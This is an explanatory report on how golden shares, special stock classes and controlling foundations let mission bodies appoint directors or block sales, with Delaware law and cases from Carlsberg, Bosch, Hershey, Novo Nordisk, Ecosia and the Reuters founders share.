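# Golden shares and special stock classes that give a mission body the right to appoint directors

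## How a share can carry the right to choose directors

A golden share is a share, often a single one, that gives its holder special rights regardless of how much of the company it represents. These can include the right to appoint directors or block a takeover. Governments have kept golden shares in companies they sold to the public. Founders have given them to mission bodies, which are foundations or trusts charged with protecting a stated purpose, such as the independence of a news agency or the careful development of artificial intelligence. A government that keeps a golden share plays a similar role.

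The right to choose directors matters because the board, rather than the stockholders, runs the business. A share, or unit of stock, usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. Stockholders use their votes to elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive, sets strategy and decides whether to put a merger to the stockholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whatever state they work in, and there the board's authority comes from section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law. Open Casebook's teaching text *DGCL Sec. 141* describes this as possibly the most important clause in the field.

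A company's charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files with the state. The charter can divide the shares into classes. All shares in a class carry the same rights, but the drafters can make those rights differ between classes almost as much as they like.

### A class with its own directors

Under section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a class of stock may have full, limited or no voting rights, along with any special rights the charter states. Section 141(d), in *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, allows the charter to give holders of any class the right to elect one or more directors. There is no minimum holding, so the holder of a class of one share, with almost no claim on profits, can elect most of the board. The charter may also set how long these directors serve and give each of them more than one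 vote at board meetings.

Ordinarily, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without cause. If that rule applied to directors elected by a class, other stockholders could undo the class's choice. Under section 141(k), only the class that elected a director can vote to remove that director without cause. (If the board is staggered, with only some seats up for election each year, even the class needs cause unless the charter provides otherwise.) The exception does not cover removal for cause, which usually means serious misconduct, so a general majority may still attempt it. Under section 223, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the remaining directors of a class may fill a vacant seat that belongs to the class, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

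The rules on charter amendments in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* make it difficult for a hostile majority to delete the clause that creates the seats. The board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable, and a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. Under section 242(b)(2), if the amendment would change the powers, preferences or special rights of a class for the worse, a majority of that class must also approve it in a separate class vote, even if the class otherwise has no vote. A foundation that owns the whole of a class can therefore veto the deletion of its own seats, and if its directors make up most of the board, the board cannot propose the amendment without their support. A charter can also require a larger majority for some action, and section 242(b)(4) then requires the same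 larger majority to repeal that requirement.

The class vote protects rights that the charter grants to a class in particular, so many other changes can leave the class worse off without requiring its consent. A dispute over Fox Corporation shows this limit. Fox's Class A stockholders ordinarily have no vote. In 2022 Fox proposed changing its charter to shield its officers from certain claims for damages, and Class A holders argued that the change needed their consent because it took away their right to bring those claims. The Delaware courts disagreed in January 2024 because the ability to sue came with owning the company's stock and was not a special right of Class A.

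### Four designs

Drafters have used special shares in four main ways. One is an appointment right, which lets the holders of a class of shares fill a set number or proportion of board seats. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, for example, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe helping to design Anthropic's Class T stock so that the trustees of a trust would elect first one, then two, then three of five directors.

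A veto share lets its holder block listed decisions, typically a takeover, the sale of important assets or a change to the share's own terms, but gives no right to elect directors. The veto can preserve an existing arrangement, but it does little to stop a board from drifting away from the company's purpose through many ordinary business decisions that are not on the list.

Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary shares, commonly ten to one. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, its founder, Kenneth Moelis, kept 96.8% of the voting power through two classes of stock, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The company also gave him a veto over major board decisions through a separate contract, so one company may combine several designs.

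A fixed-percentage share always carries a set fraction of the total vote, however many other shares the company issues. Section 151(a) allows this in Delaware by letting a share's voting power depend on facts outside the charter, such as the number of other votes in existence, provided that the charter states how those facts affect the voting power.

Super-voting and fixed-percentage shares both give their holder votes in the general election of directors, where a holder with a majority of the votes can normally fill every seat up for general election. An appointment right lets its holder name directors without winning that election, though it may cover fewer seats.

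### What happens when the company issues more shares

Suppose a foundation holds 100 shares with ten votes each, while the public holds 300 shares with one vote each. The foundation owns 25% of the capital but has about 77% of the votes (1,000 of 1,300). The company then sells new one-vote shares to the public to pay for its growth, and the foundation buys none. The foundation still has 100 shares, but they are now a smaller fraction of the total, which is called dilution.

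| Shares held by the public | Foundation's part of the capital | Foundation's part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 77% |
| 900 | 10% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 33% |

At 1,000 public shares, the foundation and the public have equal votes, so the foundation no longer has a majority. If each of the foundation's F shares carries k votes and each of the public's P shares carries one, the foundation has a majority only while kF is greater than P. Its fraction of the capital must therefore stay above 1/(k + 1), which is 9.1% with ten votes a share and 4.8% with twenty. More votes per share delay the loss of the majority, but a company that repeatedly needs outside money will eventually reach that threshold.

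A share that carries a fixed percentage of all votes has no minimum number of votes, because its count depends on how many votes the other shareholders have. If it must carry a fraction f of all votes, and the other shareholders together have V votes, then it carries V × f/(1 − f) votes. For example, a share that carries 60% of all votes has 450 votes when the others have 300, and 1,500 when they have 1,000.

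If the foundation instead holds a class that elects four of seven directors, the class keeps that right however many new shares the company sells. A larger board can weaken its control, though. If the board grows to nine and other stockholders fill the two new seats, the other five directors can outvote the class's four. Section 141(b) leaves the number of directors to the bylaws, which are usually easier to change than the charter, unless the charter fixes the number. It is also doubtful that a class vote would help. The class can elect four directors both before and after the change, so on the reasoning in the Fox case a court might well find that nothing special to the class had altered.

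Careful drafting deals with most of this. The charter can fix the size of the board, or define the right as a majority of the seats instead of a number. It can also give class directors extra votes under section 141(d). With two votes each, four class directors would outvote five others by eight to five. A class that already has its majority also has some practical protection, because the default rule in section 223 lets the directors in office fill new general seats, and the class chose most of those directors. The mission body is still exposed if stockholders vote both to enlarge the board and to fill the new seats, or while it does not yet have its majority.

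### Why the charter is firmer than a contract

Founders and investors often put such rights in a contract with the company instead of the charter, as in the Moelis contract. A pension fund challenged that contract in 2023, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, struck down several of its terms, holding that they gave the founder authority that section 141(a) reserves for the board. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision on 20 January 2026. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain the reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. Because the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, the contract was voidable, not void. A challenge to a voidable act can be defeated if it was unreasonably delayed, and the fund had waited almost nine years.

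The Supreme Court did not decide whether the contract was valid. A plaintiff who sued sooner might have won, but would have had no such case if the same terms had been in the charter. The difference between using a contract and using the charter is smaller for newer agreements, because the legislature responded to the 2024 decision by amending section 122 of the General Corporation Law to authorise contracts of this type. The amendment does not apply to older disputes.

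A second weakness of a contract is that the people it protects may not control changes to it. Footprint, a maker of biodegradable food packaging, sold Class A stock in 2019 and early 2020 to about eighty friends-and-family investors for roughly $90 million. A governance agreement gave the class one director, and the company could not alter the class's rights without that director's vote. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, Laster (2026) took the investors' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. They alleged that the company amended the agreement five times in the eighteen months after July 2021 without telling them, and that a further version, which accompanied a $500 million financing in 2023, abolished both their director and their protections.

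Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the contract claims in April 2026. The agreement allowed amendment and did not promise that the class would always have a director, and Laster declined to add a promise that the investors had not bargained for. In a separate ruling, he let certain claims against the directors proceed, according to Foley's law firm analysis, *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026).

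If the seat had been in the charter, an amendment to remove it would have needed a class vote. That vote might not have protected the friends and family, because the institutional investors behind the 2023 financing had bought $150 million of Class A stock in 2020 and were among the largest holders of the class. A class vote gives power to whoever owns most of the class, so a mission body usually wants to own all of it.

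### Whom the chosen directors serve

Laster also rejected the Footprint investors' argument that the director they elected had to vote in their interest, because Delaware law "does not generally recognize constituency directors". A director owes duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and to the stockholders as a whole, regardless of who chose the director. A director who favours the sponsor at the company's expense breaches the duty of loyalty. A contract that required such favouritism would place the director under two sets of obligations that could easily conflict.

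This is long-settled law, and *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) gives an example. Air Products made a hostile bid for Airgas and got three of its nominees elected to the Airgas board. The three questioned the other directors about their assumptions, and asked for and got outside lawyers and another financial adviser. They then joined the other directors in rejecting Air Products' offer as too low.

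The principle also protects class directors. Every director has a right to take part in the board's deliberations, so a majority cannot simply shut out a foundation's appointees. Laster and Zeberkiewicz trace this rule to a 1915 decision, which also bars directors from voting by proxy. A foundation therefore cannot send someone to vote on its instructions in a director's place.

An appointment right therefore lets the mission body choose and replace directors, but not give them orders. It can look for candidates who already care about the purpose. In an ordinary corporation, however, directors must aim at the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may weigh other interests only as a means to that end. A director who gave up profit purely for the mission would have difficulty defending that decision, even if the foundation that appointed them was sincere about the mission.

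The public benefit corporation loosens that constraint. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of such a for-profit company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. On 29 July 2026, the Court of Chancery's decision in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* made clearer how much room this gives directors. The company in that case, MPower Financing, exists to help international students pay for university (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). It ran short of cash in 2025 and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that would raise their combined holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%.

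Other stockholders sued, relying on *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling that directors who sell control of a company must seek the highest price reasonably available. Greco and Guarnera (2026) report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the court found this duty incompatible with the balancing that the statute requires, and held that it does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. The court left open whether judges should ask if the directors' balance was reasonable.

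This helps a mission body because directors can now reject the highest bid for the sake of the purpose with much less fear of a lawsuit. But the law does little to make them do so. Under section 365(b), a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The people the company is meant to benefit have no claim of their own. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Open Casebook calls the duty "a bit toothless", which seems fair.

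MPower's directors approved a deal that would transfer control to lenders, and the public benefit statute protected them. Nobody asked the court to decide whether the deal was good for students, since the plaintiffs complained only about the search for a better financial offer. The public benefit form lets directors judge how much weight to give the mission, so it matters a lot who picks them.

### Five ways the right can fail

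1. The company issues more votes. This is the main threat to super-voting shares. A company needs stockholder approval to raise the number of shares that its charter authorises, but for a listed class section 242(d) requires only more votes for than against, instead of a majority of all the shares in existence. A change in force since 1 August 2026 makes clear that a common type of older charter clause does not stand in the way. Directors who dilute voting rights do face some judicial control: LexBlog, discussing a case named *Coster*, explains that Delaware courts ask first whether the directors had legal authority and then whether they acted equitably.

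2. The board grows. The class elects as many directors as before, but others now outvote them. A right to a proportion of the seats avoids the problem, and a right to a fixed number does not.

3. The company amends, redeems or overrides the class. Section 151(b) permits stock that the company can buy back at its own option, if the terms of the stock provide for it. A merger is a less obvious danger. Laster notes that Delaware courts have regularly let companies use mergers to eliminate the protections of a class unless the text expressly covers mergers. An override is a rule that lets other holders cancel or change the mission body's rights without its consent, and founders sometimes include one on purpose. Morley and colleagues describe the override in Anthropic's charter, which a supermajority of stockholders can use, as a failsafe against the trustees.

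4. A court or a legislature voids the right. The terms that the Court of Chancery struck down in the Moelis contract had stood for almost ten years, and it took nearly two more for the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The legislature came to the aid of such contracts in the meantime, but a legislature can as easily act against a special right.

5. The holder waives the right, leaves it unused or comes to share the buyer's interests. No drafting can fully prevent this. At Footprint, two investors besides the friends and family had the power to block the 2023 financing. According to the complaint, the company agreed to spend $10 million on buying back stock from one of them and $35 million on stock from the other, and both gave their consent.

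## Foundations that hold the controlling shares, from Carlsberg to Novo Nordisk

Industrial foundations have controlled large companies since the nineteenth century, mostly in northern Europe. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) describes them as independent non-profit institutions whose main goal is to preserve a business. Danes also call them enterprise foundations.

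A foundation that holds a company's controlling shares has no owners itself, so nobody can buy it, inherit it or take its profits. The founder gives it the shares and a charter that sets out its purpose, and its board votes the shares for as long as the foundation exists. The dividends usually pay for research or charity. Anyone who wants to take over the company needs the agreement of the foundation's board, whose members would keep none of the sale price.

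Most of the large examples rely on super-voting shares. The foundations behind the Danish companies Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk each hold about 30% of the capital and more than three quarters of the votes, and the trust behind the American chocolate maker Hershey held almost the same proportions in 2002. A holder with that many votes can fill every board seat that shareholders elect, until new share issues reduce its votes below a majority or it decides to sell.

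### Carlsberg: less of the capital, most of the votes

J.C. Jacobsen founded the Carlsberg brewery in 1847 and set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, at first to run the brewery's laboratory. The foundation inherited the brewery when he died in 1887. According to the foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024), this makes it the world's oldest foundation with responsibility for an industrial company. The foundation must still use its influence to uphold Jacobsen's instruction to perfect the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit".

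Jacobsen put scholars in charge of the Carlsberg Foundation. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's five directors from among its Danish members for five-year terms. Under the foundation's 2022 charter, amendments need a unanimous proposal from the directors, a vote of the academy and the approval of the state's supervisory authority. The directors also need the authority's consent before any extraordinary transaction that might leave the foundation unable to comply with its charter.

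When Carlsberg merged with its rival Tuborg in 1970, a new clause obliged the foundation to own at least 51% of the merged company's capital. This protected the foundation's control but limited the company's growth. Once its stake fell to 51%, the foundation would have to buy 51% of any new shares, so its funds would limit how much Carlsberg could raise.

Carlsberg first got around this in 2000 by moving its brewing business into a subsidiary and bringing in outside money there. The Norwegian group Orkla took 40% of the subsidiary. That year the foundation also amended its charter so that it could accept less than full control of the brewing business in certain circumstances. Carlsberg bought Orkla out in 2004.

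In April 2007 the foundation applied to replace the requirement that it hold at least 51% of the capital with a requirement that it hold more than 25% of the capital and at least 51% of the votes. Carlsberg (2007) said the change would let it double its share capital while the foundation kept its majority. Povl Krogsgaard-Larsen, who chaired both the foundation and the company, argued that Carlsberg needed this room to take part in the mergers then under way among brewers. He and the chief executive, Nils Andersen, stressed that they had no plans to raise new capital.

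The authorities approved the change. In January 2008 Carlsberg and the Dutch brewer Heineken made an agreed offer for Scottish & Newcastle, a large British brewer, and planned to divide its businesses. Carlsberg's part would include the half of a Russian brewing group that it did not already own, the French brewer Kronenbourg, and operations in Greece, Vietnam and China.

To help pay for this, Carlsberg announced a share issue of DKK 30.5 billion in May 2008. Existing shareholders could buy one new share for each share they owned, of either class, at DKK 400, when the market price was DKK 666. All the new shares were B shares, which carry two votes each, while A shares carry 20. Carlsberg (2008) gave liquidity, or ease of trading, as the reason for issuing only B shares, but their lower voting power also protected the foundation. The issue doubled the number of shares, from 76.3 million to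 152.6 million, but increased the number of votes by only 20%.

The foundation sold subscription rights during the issue. According to Carlsberg's *Annual Report 2008*, it held 30% of the capital and 73% of the votes at the end of the year. If it had needed to buy 51% of the new shares, it would have had to pay about DKK 15.6 billion.

Carlsberg's B share finished 2008 at DKK 171, less than half of what buyers had paid in June. The company blamed the financial crisis and investors' growing fear of risk in countries such as Russia. Outside investors now supplied 70% of the capital and had 27% of the votes.

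| From | Minimum part of the capital | Minimum part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 51% | no separate minimum |
| 2007 | more than 25% | 51% |
| 2013 | none | 51% |

The foundation loosened the rule again in 2013 by dropping the minimum share of capital it had to own. Based on the holdings at the end of 2008, Carlsberg could have sold about 32 million more shares to outsiders under the 25% rule before the foundation had to buy any. With only the voting rule, it could have sold about 196 million more B shares, which is more than all the shares that existed at the time. The foundation would then have owned about 13% of the company and still had 51% of the votes.

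The foundation has stayed far from that limit. At the end of 2025 it held 30% of the capital and 78% of the votes, according to Carlsberg's *Annual Report 2025*. Its voting power had risen because there were about 20 million fewer B shares in issue and the foundation owned more of the A shares.

The foundation kept its voting majority through a doubling of the capital only because the company had a low-vote class to sell and the foundation was willing to weaken its own rule. Under the remaining rule, the foundation may not do anything that puts the 51% at risk, including selling shares, giving them away or voting for a capital increase. Under an authorisation that Carlsberg put to its shareholders in 2008, the board also could not issue so many shares that the foundation fell below its minimum.

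The 51% rule applies to the parent company, Carlsberg A/S. Under a change made in 2000 that still stands, the foundation's directors may give up control of a subsidiary that holds the brewing business if they believe the brand's survival and the business's competitiveness require it. They must keep enough influence to preserve the Carlsberg brand and beer production in Denmark. A future board could therefore give up control of most of what people think of as Carlsberg without breaching the charter.

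Other Danish foundations have also loosened their charters. Most provisions stayed the same between 2010 and 2014, but more charters began to allow the foundation to sell its company, and some foundations removed a ban on selling. A foundation can change even a charter that is hard to amend when its board and supervisors agree that the business needs it.

### Bosch: one body for the money, another for the votes

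Carlsberg's foundation both collects the dividends and casts the votes, but the German engineering group Bosch separates these roles almost completely. Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of the capital and uses the dividends to fund its work. It has transferred its votes to a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which is responsible for safeguarding the company's long-term existence and financial independence (Bosch, 2026).

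The founder, Robert Bosch, died in 1942 and left the final choice of ownership structure to his executors. According to Stewards.gr, a site that promotes this type of ownership, his will outlined three structures, and the executors picked the one that combined a foundation with a trust.

The Bosch family's holding shows that a shareholder can have a far larger share of the votes than of the capital. According to a Robert Bosch Stiftung press release, the family would give up its remaining claim on the profits by transferring about 5.4% of the capital to a non-profit company it had founded and about 2% to a charity that the Stiftung administers. The family would keep 0.001% of the capital, which would carry around 7% of the votes. That leaves Industrietreuhand with about 93% of the votes and practically none of the capital.

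*The Bosch Constitution*, by the Robert Bosch Stiftung, cites Hans Merkle, who ran the company in 1972, for one reason to keep the voting rights separate from the charity. He said the separation lets the charity work for the common good without calling the company's business practices into question. A charity that controlled a large manufacturer would have to answer for factory closures and defective products, and it might be pressed to run the business for the sake of next year's grants. Bosch's charity cannot vote for a larger dividend, and the people who hold the votes would gain very little from one.

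The obvious risk is that nobody with money at stake can remove the voting body if it makes poor decisions. The structure has also hardly been tested by dilution, unlike Carlsberg's, because Bosch's parent company is not listed on a stock exchange and has not sold new shares to the public.

### Hershey: the trust that wanted to sell

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left his shares to a trust that pays for a boarding school for disadvantaged children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust had 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods and 31% of its common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees contest court order blocking sale of Hershey Foods*. With a majority of the votes, the trust could have blocked any outside takeover.

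The trustees were worried about having so much in one investment. Hershey stock made up 58% of the trust's $5.4 billion in assets, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions. On 25 July 2002 the trust announced that it was exploring a sale. It said in its press release that the trustees had a legal responsibility to diversify and protect the trust's assets (quoted in Education Week, 2002). Such caution is normal for a trustee, since a school that depends on one company's shares is in trouble if that company fails.

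Former pupils and town residents opposed the plan almost immediately, and many feared for jobs at the local plants. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then running for governor, also opposed it. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and in August Fisher asked the county court that oversees trusts to make any sale conditional on the court's approval. He then asked for an order barring the trustees from signing a deal in the meantime.

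Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on 4 September. The order, reproduced in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, barred the trustees from making any agreement that could commit them to selling any of their Hershey shares. On appeal, the trust's lawyer, Jack Stover, argued that the order interfered with the trustees' duty to the school. Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, replied that they also owed a duty to the public.

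The appeal court sided with the attorney general on 18 September. The main principle in the court's opinion, as quoted by the Dauphin County Bar Association, is that an attorney general may inquire whether a trustee's use of a power harms the public interest, even if the trust agreement authorises that use. So the trustees' legal right to sell was not enough to protect the sale.

By then the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion. Komoroski recounts in a law review article that the trustees reached a settlement and voted against selling. The judge later dismissed the injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop, but PLANSPONSOR reports that he also ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hershey Trust pressured to expedite governance changes*, state law would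 also require the trustees to prove in court that a sale served the charity's best interests.

The trust's votes did not prevent this sale, because the trust itself was seeking it. A public official and a court stopped it under charity law, and they might have acted differently in another state or year. Carlsberg's foundation is under similar supervision, but its charter also requires its directors to keep a majority of the votes. The Hershey trustees had no such clear instruction when they weighed control of the company against the safety of their investments.

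It is also doubtful that the intervention served the trust's main purpose, which was to educate children. The company was a way to pay for that. Robert Sitkoff, a Harvard professor of trust law, told Fortune (2016) that money meant for needy children was exposed to "needless risk" that diversification could remove without lowering the expected return. By then Hershey accounted for more than two thirds of the trust's investment holdings. The endowment had grown a great deal since 2002, to $12.1 billion according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, but that growth does not show that the risk was worth taking. The workers and the town had more reason to be pleased, although the trust existed to support the school.

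### Novo Nordisk: the foundation replaces the board

A foundation can also use its votes to intervene in a business it intends to keep. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, did so in the autumn of 2025 at Novo Nordisk, the maker of the obesity drug Wegovy. The foundation's stake, held through an investment company called Novo Holdings, amounted to 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*.

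On 10 September, Novo Nordisk's recently appointed chief executive, Mike Doustdar, announced a plan to transform the company. The foundation supported both his appointment and the plan, but disagreed with the company's directors about who should sit on the board. The board, under its chair Helge Lund, proposed to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a much more extensive change.

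On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that shareholders would meet on 14 November to elect new directors. Seven of the eight directors whom shareholders had elected would not stand: Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five other independent directors. The four directors elected by employees stayed. The foundation's majority meant that the directors could not have won a contested vote, and Lund made it clear that the board had taken that majority into account when it decided to call the meeting.

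The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, as chair of the company. The foundation intended him to serve for two to three years, helping the new management restore growth and find a long-term successor. It argued that the board needed new skills and perspectives, and that the company's market was changing too quickly to wait for the annual meeting in March.

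Some other investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the company's third-largest shareholder with 1.79% in June, decided to abstain in the elections but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The pension fund for California's teachers planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). At the meeting, Lund told shareholders that the board and the foundation had been unable to agree on "governance principles" or on the names, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025).

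The objections could not change the result because investors other than the foundation had less than 23% of the votes, although they owned about 72% of the shares. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels as directors. Mikael Dolsten, one of the foundation's original candidates, did not stand. The new board had nine members, including the four employees and Kasim Kutay, the only director remaining from the old shareholder-elected group. In the announcement Novo Nordisk (2025) published after the vote, Sørensen promised to attend to the interests of all shareholders and to hear the views of the minority.

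Sørensen remained chair of the foundation but stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings noted that his successor there, Lars Green, was also on the foundation's board. The new directors' terms lasted only until Novo Nordisk's annual meeting on 26 March 2026. The foundation had already found one more candidate for that meeting, Helena Saxon, and Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the incoming board would look for two others.

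The foundation's control was effective, since it replaced most of the board within 24 days of the announcement. But the dispute was about how to run a drug company well, and neither side accused the other of giving up the mission for profit. If anything, the foundation was more impatient for growth than the board was. The episode gives little evidence of what a foundation would do if its purpose conflicted with its dividends.

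The minority shareholders' complaint also deserves some weight. Independent directors are one of the few checks on a controlling shareholder, because they can refuse a transaction that favours the controller over everyone else. If the controller can remove them all whenever they disagree, that check works only as long as the controller chooses not to do so. Investors who bought Novo Nordisk shares knew about the foundation's voting control, but they may reasonably have expected it to use that control less.

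### Steward-owned firms: a small veto share

A founder can prevent a sale without giving a foundation control of the business. In some smaller firms the foundation holds only a veto share, typically with about 1% of the votes. The people who run the firm, whom advocates call stewards, hold the other votes. They may not sell those votes for a profit or pass them to their heirs as ordinary property, and investors receive shares without votes. The foundation can block a sale of the firm and any change to these rules. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, gave such a veto to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward-ownership.

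Dilution does not weaken the veto, so the foundation does not need money to buy new shares. Nor does it need the expertise to choose directors. Like other veto shares, though, this one cannot stop a firm from drifting from its mission. Ecosia's stewards, for example, could keep the company but lose interest in planting trees. The veto would probably be hardest to use if the firm was short of money and the stewards, employees and buyer all wanted the sale, because the foundation would have to refuse them all and the firm might then close.

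### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Four well-known companies cannot show how well foundation ownership usually works, because people mostly write about foundations whose companies became large. Most of the statistical evidence comes from Denmark, where foundation ownership is common enough to study.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, by Thomsen and colleagues, uses Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies under other forms of ownership. According to its abstract, foundation ownership was much more stable, and the companies replaced their managers less often and carried less debt. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour covering their finances and investment. An earlier version of the research found that they were more likely to survive.

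Some of these results are less informative than others. Stable ownership is nearly true by definition, because the charters of many industrial foundations oblige them to keep their companies. Low turnover of managers could come from patience or from weak supervision, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures alone. Low debt makes a company safer in a recession, but it can also be a sign that the company has passed up chances to grow, a risk that worried Carlsberg before 2007. The survival result is the most interesting for anyone who wants a mission to last, because a failed company can no longer serve one.

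*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews the research and concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable. It also reports evidence that foundation-owned companies pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. But the review adds that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Its conclusion suggests that a company can stay healthy without profit-seeking owners, which many economists would have doubted, but does not establish that foundation ownership makes a company more profitable.

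The main difficulty with all such comparisons is that founders who choose this form of ownership differ from those who do not. Some have no suitable heirs, while others want to avoid a family quarrel or reduce their taxes. Many care unusually strongly about what happens to the company after their death, and may have run it cautiously for decades. They also tend to have a company worth preserving, since few people set up a foundation to own a failing business. Such a company would probably outlive the average under any owner. Researchers can partly correct for these differences by comparing firms of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure a founder's temperament.

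The source of the funding is a further reason for caution. In a correction to their 2018 study, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund the research project behind it. The Carlsberg Foundation supports another project, described in its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, to build an international database of foundation-owned companies and match them with comparable ones. The funding does not make the findings wrong, and few other institutions have much reason to pay for this work. Still, it would be good for researchers without such support to test whether the survival result holds.

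*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. It measured how separate each foundation was from its company, for instance in whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies tended to perform better economically when their foundations were more separate from them. A plausible explanation is that a foundation whose directors also run the company has nobody left to judge the company from outside. Because every company in the sample was owned by a foundation, the comparison avoids the question of why founders choose this form, but selection may still affect the result, since well-run foundations may be the ones that decide to keep their distance.

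The Carlsberg Foundation has reduced its presence on the company's board. In 2008 all five of the foundation's directors sat on that board, holding five of the eight shareholder-elected seats, although the stock exchange recommended that at least half be independent. The foundation decided in 2020 to end this practice, and since spring 2023 only two of its directors have sat on the company's board, alongside six independent members and five elected by employees. Novo Nordisk moved closer to its foundation in 2025, when Sørensen became chair of both, though the foundation described the arrangement as temporary.

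## The Reuters founders share, from the 1941 trust to Thomson Reuters

The foundations behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk own large blocks of stock, but the body that guards the independence of the international news agency Reuters owns a single share, which pays no dividend. This founders share carries no right to appoint directors, although people sometimes cite it as a model for giving a mission body control of a board. It gives the mission body a veto. Unusually, it also acquires votes when somebody buys a large stake without that body's approval, potentially enough to decide any resolution.

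### From an agreement among newspapers to a single share

In 1941 British newspapers owned Reuters through two trade associations, the Press Association and the Newspaper Proprietors Association. In wartime, the agency's foreign customers had reason to wonder whether it was passing on British propaganda. The owners were also competitors, and each had an interest in keeping Reuters out of a rival's hands. That year they made an agreement with Reuters that obliged the agency and its staff to act with integrity, independence and freedom from bias, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*. The owners also undertook to treat their shares more as a kind of trust than as an investment.

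The agreement produced the Reuters Trust Principles, which now number five. The first is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". Others require unbiased news and regard for customers outside the media. The fifth requires every effort to develop the business so that it keeps its leading position. In 2007 the first and fifth principles conflicted, and the trustees had to decide what to do.

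When Reuters listed its shares in London and New York in 1984, anyone could buy them without signing the agreement among the owners, and so without being bound by it. The directors and existing shareholders therefore moved the protection into the company's constitution, which binds every shareholder. They created one founders share, with a face value of £1, and formed a separate company to hold it. The directors of that company are known as trustees.

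The trustees could order any shareholder with more than 15% of Reuters to reduce the holding, the Sun Journal reported in 2007. They seem to have used this power early, against Rupert Murdoch, a newspaper proprietor on the Reuters board who built up a stake above the limit around the time of the flotation. The trustees told him to sell the excess and warned that they would otherwise sell it for him, and he sold. This account is second-hand and dates from about thirty years after the event. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who chaired the trustees from 2013, heard it from his predecessor and repeated it in an interview for The Baron's *Principles and power*.

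### What happens at 15%

Reuters is now part of Thomson Reuters, an Ontario corporation whose main business is information and software for lawyers, accountants and companies. A 2008 draft of Thomson Reuters' *Restated Articles of Incorporation*, the equivalent of a Delaware charter, sets out the founders share in detail. The company has since amended its articles, but its *Annual Report 2025* describes the same ownership thresholds and general effect.

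In ordinary times, the founders share company can attend and speak at shareholder meetings and require the board to call one. It cannot vote in the election of directors.

This changes when someone comes to own 15% or more of the voting shares without the trustees' approval. Under the 2008 articles, shares held by associates and by anyone acting together with the buyer count toward the 15%, so a group cannot avoid the limit by splitting its stake. The board can ask a shareholder to declare who really owns the shares. A shareholder who has not answered within 14 days is treated as having crossed the threshold until the board is satisfied otherwise.

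The founders share company may then vote on every matter put to shareholders, but at this stage it cannot choose which way to vote. If it votes, it must cast one hundred votes for a resolution for each vote the other shareholders cast for it, and one hundred against for each vote they cast against it.

Suppose an unapproved buyer owns 20 of a company's 100 voting shares and proposes a resolution that most of the other shareholders oppose.

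| | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved buyer | 20 | 0 |
| Other shareholders | 32 | 48 |
| Founders share | 3,200 | 4,800 |
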